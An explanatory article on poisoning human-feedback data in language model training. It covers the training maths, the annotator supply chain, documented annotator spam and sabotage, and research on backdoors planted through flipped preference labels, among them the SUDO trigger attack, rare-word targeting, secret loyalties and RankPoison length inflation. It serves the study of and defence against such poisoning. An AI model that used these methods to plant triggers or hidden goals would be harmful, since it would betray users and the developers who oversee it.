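# Security of human feedback data in language model training: dishonest annotators, coordinated labelling and insiders

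## How do human judgements get into a language model, and who handles them on the way?

Companies that build language models train them first on huge amounts of text and then on human judgements: example answers, comparisons between answers, scores, and written standards for what a good answer contains. This later phase, called post-training, strongly affects whether a chatbot follows instructions, how it talks and what it refuses to do. Most of the judgements come from annotators (also called raters or contractors), whom AI laboratories usually recruit through vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor. Others come from ordinary users of the chatbot. Security of human feedback data is about what happens when some of these people, or somebody who handles their work later, want the model to behave wrongly.

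### One preference pair, from label to model

In an invented example, the prompt is "A caller from my bank wants the login code I just got by text. Should I read it out?" Answer A tells the user to hang up and ring the number printed on the bank card. Answer B tells the user to read out the code, because the bank needs it. An annotator marks A as the better answer. The prompt, the two answers and the label together make a preference pair, to which the annotator may contribute only a single click.

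Laboratories usually begin post-training with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate written answers. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, put the whole sequence into one notation, which the formulas below follow with small changes. For SFT it is

$$\pi_{\text{sft}}=\arg\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\log \pi(y\mid x)\right]$$

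Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the example answer, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes exactly that answer to that prompt. Training aims for the model, among those it could reach, that gives the example answers the highest average log-probability over the dataset, so whoever writes $y$ chooses the words that the model learns to produce.

The preferred answer from the bank-caller pair can enter training at this point. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a dishonest annotator on preference data that Anthropic had published, and they fine-tuned their starting models on the preferred answer of each pair. A model trained this way would learn to imitate answer A, or answer B if the annotator had marked that one instead.

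The label does its main work in the reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number $r(x,y)$. To connect such numbers with human choices, engineers use the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. Writing $y^+$ for the answer that the annotator preferred and $y^-$ for the other one, the probability of that choice is

$$P(y^+\succ y^-\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

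and the loss that training tries to make small is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}=-\log P(y^+\succ y^-\mid x)$$

averaged over all pairs. In words: subtract one score from the other, squeeze the difference into the range from 0 to 1, and read the result as the chance that a person prefers the first answer. The loss is large when the reward model gave a low chance to the choice that the annotator recorded. Only the gap between the scores matters, so a score of 5 means nothing by itself.

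Suppose the half-trained reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, a gap of 1. The honest label, which prefers A, then has a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31. If the label is reversed, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. A label pulls on the score gap in proportion to the probability that the reward model had given to the opposite choice, so the reversed label pulls about 2.7 times as hard as the honest one would.

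If many people label this same pair and a share $q$ of them reverse it, the pulls from honest and reversed labels balance where the loss is lowest, when the gap between the two rewards equals $\log\frac{1-q}{q}$. With one reversal in ten, the gap settles at about 2.2 and the reward model still gives A a 0.9 probability of being preferred. Real reward models generalise across different pairs, so the balance is only approximate, but scattered false labels probably still weaken a preference without overturning it, as long as honest labels on similar material outnumber them. An attacker does better to target prompts where honest labels are scarce, such as those containing an odd word nobody else uses.

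Next comes reinforcement learning. The language model writes its own answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model in small steps towards higher scores. The goal is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{sft}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

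Training looks for the model whose answers earn the highest average score after subtracting a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model. The drift is measured by the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how much likelier the new model is to write them than the SFT model was. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty. The smaller it is, the further the model can move from its starting point to follow the reward model, including where the reward model is wrong.

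No one labels anything during this stage, but the annotator who handled the bank-caller pair influences it through the reward model's scores. If the laboratory reuses the annotators' prompts, those are a second channel of influence. Rando and Tramèr assume this reuse, following Anthropic's published method, and their attack depends on it. The whole route, from preference pairs through a reward model to PPO, is the classic form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

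Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. The trick is a piece of algebra. The model that best satisfies the PPO goal gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{sft}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solve this for the score, and $r$ becomes $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so that term cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. Writing $g(y)$ for the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities, what remains is a loss on the language model itself:

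$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y^+)-g(y^-)\,]\big),\qquad g(y)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{sft}}(y\mid x)}$$

DPO compares how much more likely each answer has become since SFT, and trains the model until the preferred answer has gained more than the rejected one. At the first step the new and old models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and each answer in a pair is given a 50% chance of being preferred. From then on, each label changes the language model directly, which may be why earlier work cited by Sanderson and colleagues found DPO easier to poison than PPO. Laboratories can also use the two methods in sequence. In one pipeline that Sanderson and colleagues study, DPO comes before PPO, and the DPO model replaces the SFT model in the drift penalty.

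### What laboratories buy in 2026

Although three of the five formulas above concern pairs, many annotators now do work other than choosing between two answers. Dzieza (2026), in *You Could Be Next*, interviewed more than 30 people in the industry for The Verge and New York Magazine and traced the change to worries about a plateau in early 2025. Training on graded answers had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were still too unreliable to use. Programming was the exception, since a computer can check whether code runs. Financial analysis and advertising copy have no such test, so the laboratories began paying professionals to write tests for them.

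The product is a rubric, a detailed checklist of what a good answer to a particular prompt must contain. Some workers write rubrics, while others grade the rubrics, grade a chatbot's answers against them, or write the ideal answer, known in the trade as a golden output. Others write reasoning traces, which set out each step towards the golden output in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself, or look for "stumpers", requests that the current model fails. On one Mercor project that Dzieza describes, hundreds of people wrote prompts along with their golden outputs and rubrics, spending several hours on each task.

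Scale AI recruits and manages annotators through a platform called Outlier. Outlier's *Become the expert that AI learns from* lists three common tasks: writing a hard question with its correct answer, creating grading rubrics, and rating or ranking answers. Fortune (2026) describes Mercor contractors who use rubrics to grade a model's attempt at a financial memo or a legal brief.

Developers still use plain rating. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by 404 Media, reports that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and critique the replies, partly to make the chatbot less sycophantic. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review. According to International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, the reviewers summarise what the user wanted and then score several versions of the reply from one to seven. These scores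 are easy to convert into preference pairs. Four replies with four different scores yield six pairs, so a careless or hostile reviewer can spoil six pairs by misrating one set of replies.

Golden outputs and reasoning traces can serve as the target $y$ in supervised fine-tuning. Rankings are used to train a reward model or, with DPO, the language model itself. A rubric can replace the reward model. A grader, often another language model, checks each new answer against the rubric, and the share of criteria met becomes the reward. A rubric writer has more influence per item than a ranker, because a preference label settles one comparison while a rubric may score every answer the model tries on that prompt during training. But a rubric is also easier to review, since a second expert can read it and object to a strange criterion, while a click on A or B gives a reviewer much less to examine.

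### The supply chain

Suppose a laboratory orders the bank-caller pair commercially. Its staff decide what kind of judgement they want, write guidelines, and either supply the prompts or ask annotators to invent them. A Project Lily reviewer complained that its guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*.

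The order goes to a vendor, which recruits the workers, sometimes through another firm. One worker in Dzieza's article answered a LinkedIn post from a recruiter called Crossing Hurdles, reached Mercor's site and did a video interview with an AI named Melvin. Mercor then asked the worker to sign a contract, undergo a background check and install monitoring software on their own computer. Vendor staff assign the work, set the pay and answer questions in Slack.

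Annotators work on a platform, the software that displays the two answers and records their choice. They usually don't learn whose model is being trained. Managers speak of "the client", projects have codenames, and contracts forbid workers who find out from telling even their colleagues. This secrecy might hinder someone who wants to attack a particular laboratory, but workers sometimes find out anyway. A designer whom Dzieza interviewed knew that a video-tagging job was for Meta, and the contractors on Project Lily were plainly reading ChatGPT conversations. The same rules probably make it harder for an honest worker to warn the laboratory about something odd.

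A reviewer, often another contractor, then checks the annotator's work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, quotes an internal document for contractors who check other contractors' work, including for forbidden use of AI. Approved work goes into a stored dataset, and engineers at the laboratory filter it, mix it with other data and start the training run. By then, the records may no longer identify the annotator. Each record in the public Anthropic data, as Rando and Tramèr describe it, consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, with no field identifying who made the choice. A laboratory that trains from records in that form and keeps no separate log cannot remove one person's labels after discovering that the person was dishonest.

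Ordinary users' judgements take a shorter route into the model. Chat products let people rate an answer with a thumb up or down, or pick the better of two replies. A pick between two replies is already a preference pair, made by someone no vendor has screened. Users' conversations can also become the prompts that contractors judge, even if the users rate nothing. The setting that permits this is on by default for OpenAI's Free, Plus and Pro accounts, according to International Business Times Australia, and off by default for business and education customers, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic reviews only the conversations of users who have its setting switched on, according to The Insider's Russian-language account of the investigation (2026). A user who wanted to plant a prompt could not control whether the laboratory selected it or how the contractor labelled it.

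### How many people

Published figures for the size of the workforce measure different things. According to an internal document that Cox obtained, projects for OpenAI can include more than 10,000 contractors, which is the firmest figure for a single client. Dzieza reports that a Meta project at Mercor had about 5,000.

Mercor told Dzieza that around 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, and a spokesperson told Fortune that the company hired 30,000 contractors during 2025, 80% of them in the United States. A weekly headcount and a year's hiring would not necessarily match, so one figure may be a garbled version of the other. The weekly figure fits the company's other claims. Mercor says it pays out 4 million dollars a day, at an average of more than 95 dollars an hour. That comes to roughly 295,000 hours a week, or about ten hours for each of 30,000 people, which is plausible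 for work with no set hours. Mercor's figure of over 5 million experts must therefore count everyone in its network, most of whom are not working in a given week.

Scale AI's figure of more than 700,000 contributors deserves similar care. It matches the number on Outlier's recruiting site, which in April 2026 described the 700,000 as people "working and earning" in one place and "onboarded" in another. By August Outlier had raised the number to 900,000 in 52 countries. Over the same months, the number of experts it claimed to have helped rose from one million to nine million, on a page that still contained placeholder text. These advertising numbers give some idea of how many people have signed up, but very little idea of how many label data on an ordinary day.

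The concentration of the business may matter more for security than the headcount. According to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said in November 2026 that the company has produced evaluations and training data for every frontier laboratory, and it now reports over 100 customers. If Foody is right, someone with access inside one vendor might be able to reach several laboratories' data.

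Working conditions vary widely across this workforce, and they affect how much honest error the data contain. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America study based on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, found a median wage of 15 dollars an hour, far below Mercor's reported average. Of those surveyed, 87% said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. The sample is small and a union helped to run the survey, so the exact share is uncertain. Wrong labels from untrained, hurried workers can look just like sabotage.

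### What each position lets an attacker change

Some security terms are needed before the positions can be compared. Data poisoning means corrupting training data in order to change what the trained model does, and the poisoning rate is the share of the dataset's examples that the attacker has corrupted. The simplest method is a label flip: the annotator marks answer B, the one that gives the code away, as the better answer. (Sanderson and colleagues use "label-flipping" more broadly, so that it also covers replacing a written answer in the SFT data.)

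A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a model could give sound advice about bank callers but give the opposite advice whenever the message contains a certain word. Rando and Tramèr used "SUDO" as the trigger. Researchers measure such attacks by the attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which the trained model does what the attacker wanted. In a Sybil attack, one person or group acts through many accounts that appear to belong to separate people, so apparent agreement among forty annotators may be one person's opinion. An insider is anyone with authorised access to the data or its handling, from an annotator to a laboratory engineer.

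| Position | What this person can change | What stays out of direct reach |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | The prompt, and a rating where the product asks for one | Which conversations the laboratory selects, and how contractors judge them |
| Rater of ready-made answers | The label only | The prompt and the wording of the answers |
| Annotator who writes prompts and ranks answers | The prompt and the label | The wording of the answers, and all scoring during PPO |
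| Expert who writes example answers | The full text that the model will imitate, and often the prompt | Other people's examples |
| Rubric writer | The criteria that decide the reward on a prompt | The answers that the model tries |
| Reviewer | Whether other people's work passes, fails or goes back for correction | Work that other reviewers handle |
| Author of the guidelines | The standard that every annotator on the project applies | Individual labels |
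| Insider who can edit the stored dataset | Any part of any record within that access, and possibly which records go into training | Logs and copies held elsewhere |

An attacker who can change both prompts and labels can do more than one who can change only labels, because planting a backdoor with an invented trigger requires getting the trigger into the prompts. In Anthropic's published data, a single annotator both chose the prompt and ranked the answers, so one person could insert a trigger and choose the labels to match. Rando and Tramèr point out that a laboratory could give the two tasks to different people. Project Lily already separates them, since its prompts come from users. A rater there could still use a naturally occurring word as the trigger, for example by flipping labels whenever a prompt mentions a certain company or politician, but could not introduce a secret password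 without help from somebody who writes prompts.

Even an annotator who writes the prompt and labels the answers can only choose between answers the model wrote. If the model gives two safe replies to a harmful request, the annotator has no harmful one to prefer. The annotator also cannot score the answers the model writes later, during PPO, because the reward model does that. For these reasons, Rando and Tramèr expected RLHF to be harder to poison than supervised fine-tuning, where an attacker hired to write answers can write a harmful one directly.

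An attacker further up the chain does not have to produce the false labels personally. Someone who slips a sentence into the guidelines changes the work of every honest annotator who follows them, and because the resulting labels agree with one another, comparing annotators would reveal nothing unusual. The new instruction might also go unnoticed on a project where the guidelines change every few weeks and already contradict themselves. Someone who edits the stored records does not need the annotators at all. The edit comes after the reviewers have finished, so probably only a comparison with an earlier copy or a log of changes would reveal it.

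## Has anyone attacked human feedback data in practice?

People have put a lot of bad feedback into training pipelines, mostly for money or because they were in a hurry. Deliberate sabotage is far less well documented. One anonymous contractor told a reporter in 2026 that they had chosen the worst answers on purpose, and nobody has publicly confirmed that an annotator planted a backdoor in a released model.

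Careless and hostile labels can look alike in the dataset, so almost all the evidence about intent comes from leaked documents and workers willing to talk.

### Carelessness

Raters have complained for years that they get too little time to do the job well. A rater for Google's Bard chatbot said an automatic system flagged people for taking their time, according to Fortune (2023). Google disputed this and said the contracting firm Appen handled performance reviews. In SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool*, a former rater recalls time limits too short for a considered answer. Many raters describe the same problem in a Guardian article that Casilli (2025) reposted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing*. One interviewee in that article, a technical writer from Texas, took a job as a "writing analyst" and learned on the first day that it meant rating and moderating AI output.

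Honest mistakes partly cancel out, because some raters err towards answer A and others towards answer B. But hurry probably also leads raters to make the same mistakes. A rater with no time to check the facts will tend to pick the answer that sounds more confident, and if thousands of raters do that, the reward model learns to score confidence above accuracy.

### Cheating for pay

The best-documented case happened at Scale AI, on work for Google. Sam Blum of Inc. magazine broke the story in June 2025, and Techmeme's *Scale AI's efforts to train Google's Gemini were flooded with "spammy behavior"* describes unqualified contractors submitting shoddy work. According to Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, Scale was supposed to staff a programme called Bulba Experts with authorities in the relevant fields. From March 2023 to April 2024, contributors flooded it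 with gibberish, false information and AI-generated reasoning, which internal documents called spam.

A former queue manager, who reviewed and approved this work, told Inc. that nobody ran background checks or verified the degrees that clients had asked for. The team that assigned contributors once "dumped 800 spammers" on the manager's group, and they spammed every task. Many spammers were paid, and some of those Scale caught came back through a VPN, which hides where a user is connecting from. Elsewhere in the industry, people buy accounts that have already passed the checks. Scale's countermeasures were crude. Memos called for turning away or removing contributors from Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela, and supervisors were advised to run entries through ZeroGPT, a tool that tries to detect AI-written text.

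Scale told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had safeguards to "detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". The claim about safeguards could be true even if the former workers are right, since a company can pay for a bad answer and still delete it before delivery. But the queue manager said there weren't enough people to track the spammers down, and no published figure shows how much spam reached Google. The case is good evidence that strangers could get bad data past a large vendor's hiring and payment checks, but weaker evidence that they damaged Gemini.

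Scale also had trouble deciding who was cheating. Ticong (2025) reports in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* that Business Insider found dozens of the company's project documents publicly accessible online, some of them editable. The files listed some workers as cheating and others as mistakenly banned.

More recent reports are mainly about annotators who hand the work to a chatbot. In the 404 Media report of 22 September 2026, an OpenAI contractor said that using AI is "pretty much the one thing" that quickly gets people removed from a project, and that in a group of thousands, "tons" had been caught. Another contractor admitted using AI and shared what looked like a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Two of the report's sources worked for Mercor, which said its contracts forbid the practice and that it immediately removes anyone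 it confirms has done it. OpenAI gave no detailed public reply, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

Cox obtained the instructions for the reviewers who check workers' writing for AI use. Reviewers may not use GPTZero or any other detection tool, because such tools are unreliable, and they may not use AI themselves, including Grammarly. They must judge the overall pattern of someone's work and never tell the worker what made them suspicious, since that would teach people what to hide. In practice they look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation such as too many em dashes, and suspiciously fast work. Reviewers who are unsure post examples in Slack and ask their colleagues "Is this AI?" The answer is usually yes, but the reviewers' agreement doesn't show how many honest writers they have removed.

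Careful cheats know these signs. New Scientist interviewed several of them in 2026, and HuffPost Greece published an account of the interviews. A worker going by "Alice" said that only the most careless people get caught, because anyone else can tell the chatbot to avoid the usual habits. "Bob" used AI illicitly as a trainer and was then promoted to a job catching others who did the same. A monitoring tool took screenshots at random, and some showed ChatGPT open in another tab. Afraid of losing the income, "Carol" first had a chatbot check work against the guidelines and later ran everything through one.

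Estimates of how common this is vary with the workers studied. In 2023 researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, were using AI on the job (Advisor Perspectives, 2023). The study had only 44 workers, who summarised medical abstracts, according to *Generated Data Fouls Human Datasets*. More recently, Prolific, a company that recruits people for online surveys, found little sign of chatbots among its participants, but Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) notes that the study used only participants with high approval ratings. Sean Westwood, a Dartmouth political scientist who had published a more alarming study, pointed out that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outsiders test its detection tool. Workers on Mechanical Turk and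 Prolific are too different from Mercor's professionals for either study to provide a rate for them.

Such cheating is likely to harm preference labels by making raters repeat the same mistakes. If a hundred raters ask the same chatbot which answer is better, they contribute one opinion a hundred times, including any mistakes the chatbot makes. A more common worry, though a less likely harm, is model collapse, in which models get worse when developers train them on AI-written text. Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham told New Scientist that full collapse probably doesn't happen in the real world, since even 10% human data offsets it.

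### A contractor who chose the worst answers

Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had trained models for several companies and sometimes picked the worst output to sabotage the training. At other times, the contractor paid no attention and chose at random. The contractor doubted that any of this mattered much, because "hundreds of other people" were rating the same kind of material.

The doubt is easy to test with arithmetic. Suppose 500 raters do equal amounts of work, and honest raters prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time. One saboteur judges every pair as the others would and then records the opposite, which flips one label in 500, or 0.2%. If $p$ is the true preference and $\varepsilon$ is the share of labels flipped, the preference that appears in the data is

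$$p'=(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)=0.998\times0.8+0.002\times0.2=0.7988$$

The reward model learns a gap between the two scores equal to the log-odds, $\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}$. The saboteur reduces this gap from 1.386 to about 1.379, or by half a percent. If the saboteur chose at random instead, the gap would fall only to 1.383, about half the loss. So the contractor was right about a general pool of raters.

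The table extends the example to other situations.

| Who supplies the bad labels | How often A appears to win | Learned score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80% | 1.386 |
| One rater in 500, choosing at random | 79.94% | 1.383 |
| One rater in 500, reversing every label | 79.88% | 1.379 |
| Four raters in ten, choosing at random | 68% | 0.754 |
| One rater in five, reversing every label | 68% | 0.754 |
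| A saboteur with 80% of the labels on prompts containing a rare word, reversing them all | 32% on those prompts | −0.754 on those prompts |

A large crowd of people clicking at random, as in the Bulba case, can do real damage. If 40% of labels are random, the gap between the scores of A and the worse answer shrinks by nearly half, so the same drift penalty in PPO keeps the model closer to where it started. A still scores higher, because random labels push the score up as often as down and so can never reverse a preference. Indiscriminately flipping labels puts the worse answer ahead only if more than half of all labels are flipped.

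Small projects are more vulnerable. A laboratory that wants judgements on, say, Icelandic tax law may have only five raters, and one of them could do as much harm as 200 people clicking at random in a pool of 500. The contractor's reasoning also fails for people who write rubrics or example answers, because no crowd votes on the same item.

In the last row of the table, the saboteur targets one rare word. Suppose each of the 500 raters labels 100 pairs, for 50,000 in all. The saboteur writes the prompts for their 100 pairs as well as labelling them, and puts the word in every prompt. Honest raters happen to produce another 25 pairs containing it. The bad labels are still 0.2% of the dataset, the same share that had little effect earlier, but they are 80% of the labels from which the reward model can learn about that word. When the word appears, the reward model now scores the worse answer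 higher, and PPO trains the language model towards that answer.

The other 49,875 pairs do little to stop this because they don't contradict it. Sanderson and colleagues give an example of a clean record, in which a request for a terrorist attack plan is followed by a refusal. Their triggered pairs teach the reward model to prefer compliance when the trigger is present. A model can learn both by refusing normally and complying when it sees the trigger. By contrast, a saboteur who reverses labels on everything contradicts the honest raters on every topic and is outweighed each time. The arithmetic assumes that the reward model detects the trigger word and treats prompts containing it separately. Experiments would have to show whether 100 pairs are enough for that.

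### Who would want to

Most of the bad data that has come to light was produced for money. The Bulba spammers wanted to be paid for as little work as possible, and had no reason to care what Google's model learned. Other people profit from changing what a chatbot tells its users. The OECD's *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026) describes marketing firms filling a Reddit forum about biohacking with promotional posts so that ChatGPT and Google's AI search would repeat them. A company with that aim could in principle pay raters to favour answers that mention its products, but there is no reported case of this.

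Many annotators have grievances. Outlier has advertised training work in Britain below the legal minimum wage, and some of its onboarding was unpaid, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*. Tom's Hardware reported that Google laid off more than 200 AI contractors in 2025, and that some of them believed it was because of complaints about pay and conditions. Alice told New Scientist that companies wanting quality data should offer quality contracts. Still, resentment mostly seems to lead people to cheat, complain or quit. The saboteur who spoke to Cox described feeling guilty at first about doing this kind of work, which sounds more like an objection to AI itself than resentment over working conditions.

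Political opponents of AI have organised to corrupt training data, but they do it through websites. A project called Poison Fountain urges website owners to link to corrupted data so that AI companies' crawlers collect it, according to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*. Futurism cites a source who told The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies. If so, some of them might have had access to feedback data, but their public campaign uses the open web. TechRadar describes a wider movement with similar aims and notes that AI companies filter and review their datasets before training.

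Rivalry between laboratories has changed which data vendors they use. After Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, OpenAI said it was phasing out its work with Scale, although Fortune (2025) reports that the wind-down had already begun. Nobody accused Meta of tampering with a competitor's labels. The wish to keep its plans private would be reason enough for a laboratory to leave a vendor that a rival half owns.

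The closest evidence about state attacks on feedback data comes from ordinary remote jobs. North Korean workers using false or stolen identities got into more than 320 companies in 12 months, according to CrowdStrike figures in Fortune (2025). Nine security officials said in Axios' *How North Korea's IT army is hacking the global job market* (2025) that every Fortune 500 company they had met had hired one by accident. The main aim is to earn money for the regime, though there have been a few cases of espionage or extortion, according to Okta's *How AI services power the DPRK’s IT contracting scams* (2025). None of these reports mentions data labelling, but they suggest that a state could place people in a remote annotation workforce if it wanted to.

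States that want to influence chatbots can also plant text on the web. This is easier than tampering with human feedback because it doesn't require getting anyone hired, and one page can reach several laboratories. Russia has automated the spread of false stories meant for chatbots to pick up, according to an article excerpted in WhoWhatWhy's *Large Language Models, misinformation, polluted data sets*. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) follows text planted on web pages through crawling, extraction and filtering to measure whether it ends up in training data.

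### Why no confirmed case is weak evidence

The publicly known deliberate attacks came through other channels. In 2016 Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because trolls had got it to post offensive tweets (*Large Language Models as Search Engines*, 2025). Lakera, an AI security company, describes a 2025 case called Basilisk Venom, in which hidden prompts in code comments on GitHub poisoned a fine-tuned model. Attackers have broken into Mercor, and an intern at ByteDance sabotaged model training, but neither incident is known to have involved an annotator's labels. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* reports that none of the analyst or survey sources it checked contained even a rough rate for data poisoning in general.

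How reassuring this is depends on whether the public would have heard. Let $P$ be someone's initial probability that an annotator has planted a backdoor in a major model, and let $d$ be the chance that such an attack would be public by now. Having heard of none, that person should lower the probability to

$$\frac{P(1-d)}{P(1-d)+(1-P)}$$

The public learns of an attack only if somebody notices the odd behaviour, traces it to the labels and discloses it. If each step has a 50% chance once the previous one has happened, the chance $d$ that an attack becomes public is one in eight. An initial 20% estimate that an attack has occurred then falls only to about 18% when none is reported. If $d$ were 90%, it would fall to 2.4%. These inputs are invented, but low values of $d$ seem more realistic. Tracing is difficult when stored records don't identify the annotator, and a vendor that found a saboteur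 would have commercial reasons to keep quiet.

The chance of noticing an attack also depends on its type. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note that its author calls rough, tentatively suggests that audits that only test a model's behaviour could probably catch a secret loyalty (a hidden goal of serving some person or group) today. It suggests that a loyalty activated by a password would be very hard for audits to catch. The lack of public cases is therefore stronger evidence against crude, always-on corruption than against a backdoor whose trigger only the attacker knows.

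Another reason to start with a low $P$ is that an attacker of this kind needs some control over prompts as well as labels, enough technical knowledge to target the attack, and a motive they couldn't satisfy more easily by posting on the web. Few of the people in the cases above had all three. The Bulba spammers had the access and worked for a vendor that barely checked what they submitted, but as far as anyone has reported, they used that access only to get paid for gibberish.

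## What can a dishonest annotator make a model do?

In four studies from 2023 and 2024, poisoned feedback made chatbots obey harmful requests after a secret word, pad their answers, work a company's name into unrelated replies and perform worse when given a trigger. The researchers themselves corrupted a few percent of the records in public sets of preference pairs, then trained open models on the result. None of the studies placed a dishonest annotator in a real workforce. Some of the simulated attackers could only flip labels, while others wrote whole answers.

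### Obeying harmful requests after a secret word

Rando and Tramèr tested a close variant of the rare-word attack described earlier. They used the roughly 42,500 Anthropic pairs in which annotators had picked the more harmless answer. In a small share of these, they added SUDO to the end of the prompt and swapped the chosen and rejected answers. If the attack succeeds, the attacker can add SUDO to any question and get an answer the model would otherwise refuse.

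The reward model has to change first. If $y^+$ is the harmless answer, $y^-$ the harmful one and $t$ the trigger, the attacker wants

$$r(x,y^+)>r(x,y^-)\qquad\text{but}\qquad r(x+t,\,y^+)<r(x+t,\,y^-)$$

So the ranking stays correct on ordinary prompts but reverses when the prompt ends in SUDO. The results for a reward model with 7 billion parameters (7B) show both effects. Accuracy here is the share of test pairs in which the reward model gives the original annotator's preferred answer the higher score.

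| Poisoned share | Poisoned pairs | Accuracy on ordinary prompts | Accuracy with SUDO added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | about 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | about 1,280 | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | about 2,130 | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so with 212 poisoned pairs the reward model already scores the harmful answer higher more often than not. Perfectly reversing a reward model that is right 74% of the time would give 26%, so the reversal is almost complete at 5% poisoning, and doubling the poisoned share adds very little. A 13B reward model behaved in much the same way. The choice of trigger hardly mattered, and a single dollar sign worked about as well as a string of random characters.

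Getting the backdoor from the reward model into the chatbot was much harder. Rando and Tramèr ran PPO on 7B and 13B language models, tested each on 224 prompts with and without SUDO, and scored the replies with a clean reward model. In both sizes, the backdoor appeared only at about 5% poisoning and grew stronger at 10%. In one sample prompt, the user claims to be a reporter and wants to plant a mayor's DNA at a crime scene. The 13B model trained with 5% poisoning told the user not to do it, but when SUDO was added, it agreed that this would be a good way to frame the mayor.

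PPO can only reward answers that the language model writes, which probably explains most of this gap. A model that nearly always refuses seldom produces a harmful reply for the poisoned reward model to score highly, and at 5% poisoning only one prompt in twenty contains the trigger. A higher poisoning rate makes the reward model more confident and puts the trigger in more of the language model's training prompts, both of which help the attacker.

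Two variations worked with only 3% of the prompts poisoned. The first ran PPO over the data twice. This gave a weaker backdoor than one pass at 5%, even though the model was trained on more triggered prompts in total, so the share of poisoned prompts seems to matter more than the number of times the model is trained on them. The second variation poisoned only the most harmful conversations about murder. That backdoor worked well on murder but carried over poorly to other harmful topics.

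Rando and Tramèr also trained 7B models on the same poisoned data with supervised fine-tuning alone, at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%. This produced no general backdoor, even though the models had imitated the harmful answers directly. They argue that PPO makes the backdoor generalise. In fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce particular harmful answers to particular triggered prompts, and nothing trains it to do the same on a new topic. The reward model can apply its reversed ranking to any topic, so PPO rewards harmful replies wherever SUDO appears. The experiment clearly shows that the two methods give different results, but it doesn't isolate the cause.

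### Padding the answers

An attacker who can't write prompts can still change how a model behaves. In *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), the attacker could only flip labels and aimed to make the model's answers longer. Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word, so longer answers cost users more.

Their method, RankPoison, chooses which labels to flip in three steps. It first collects the pairs in which the preferred answer is shorter, since flipping those teaches the reward model to favour length. It then keeps only pairs whose two answers get similar safety scores from a clean reward model, so that a flip does little damage to safety. Finally, it flips the remaining pairs with the largest difference in length, up to 5% of the dataset. Wang and colleagues flipped about 16,500 labels this way in a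 public safety dataset of 330,000 pairs and trained a 7B model with PPO. For comparison, they flipped the same number of labels at random among the pairs with a shorter preferred answer.

| Training labels | Average reply | Replies longer than the clean model's | Replies classed as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63.1 tokens | n/a | 7.4% |
| 5% flipped at random | 73.5 tokens | 57.1% | 13.7% |
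| 5% flipped by RankPoison | 85.6 tokens | 73.1% | 9.9% |

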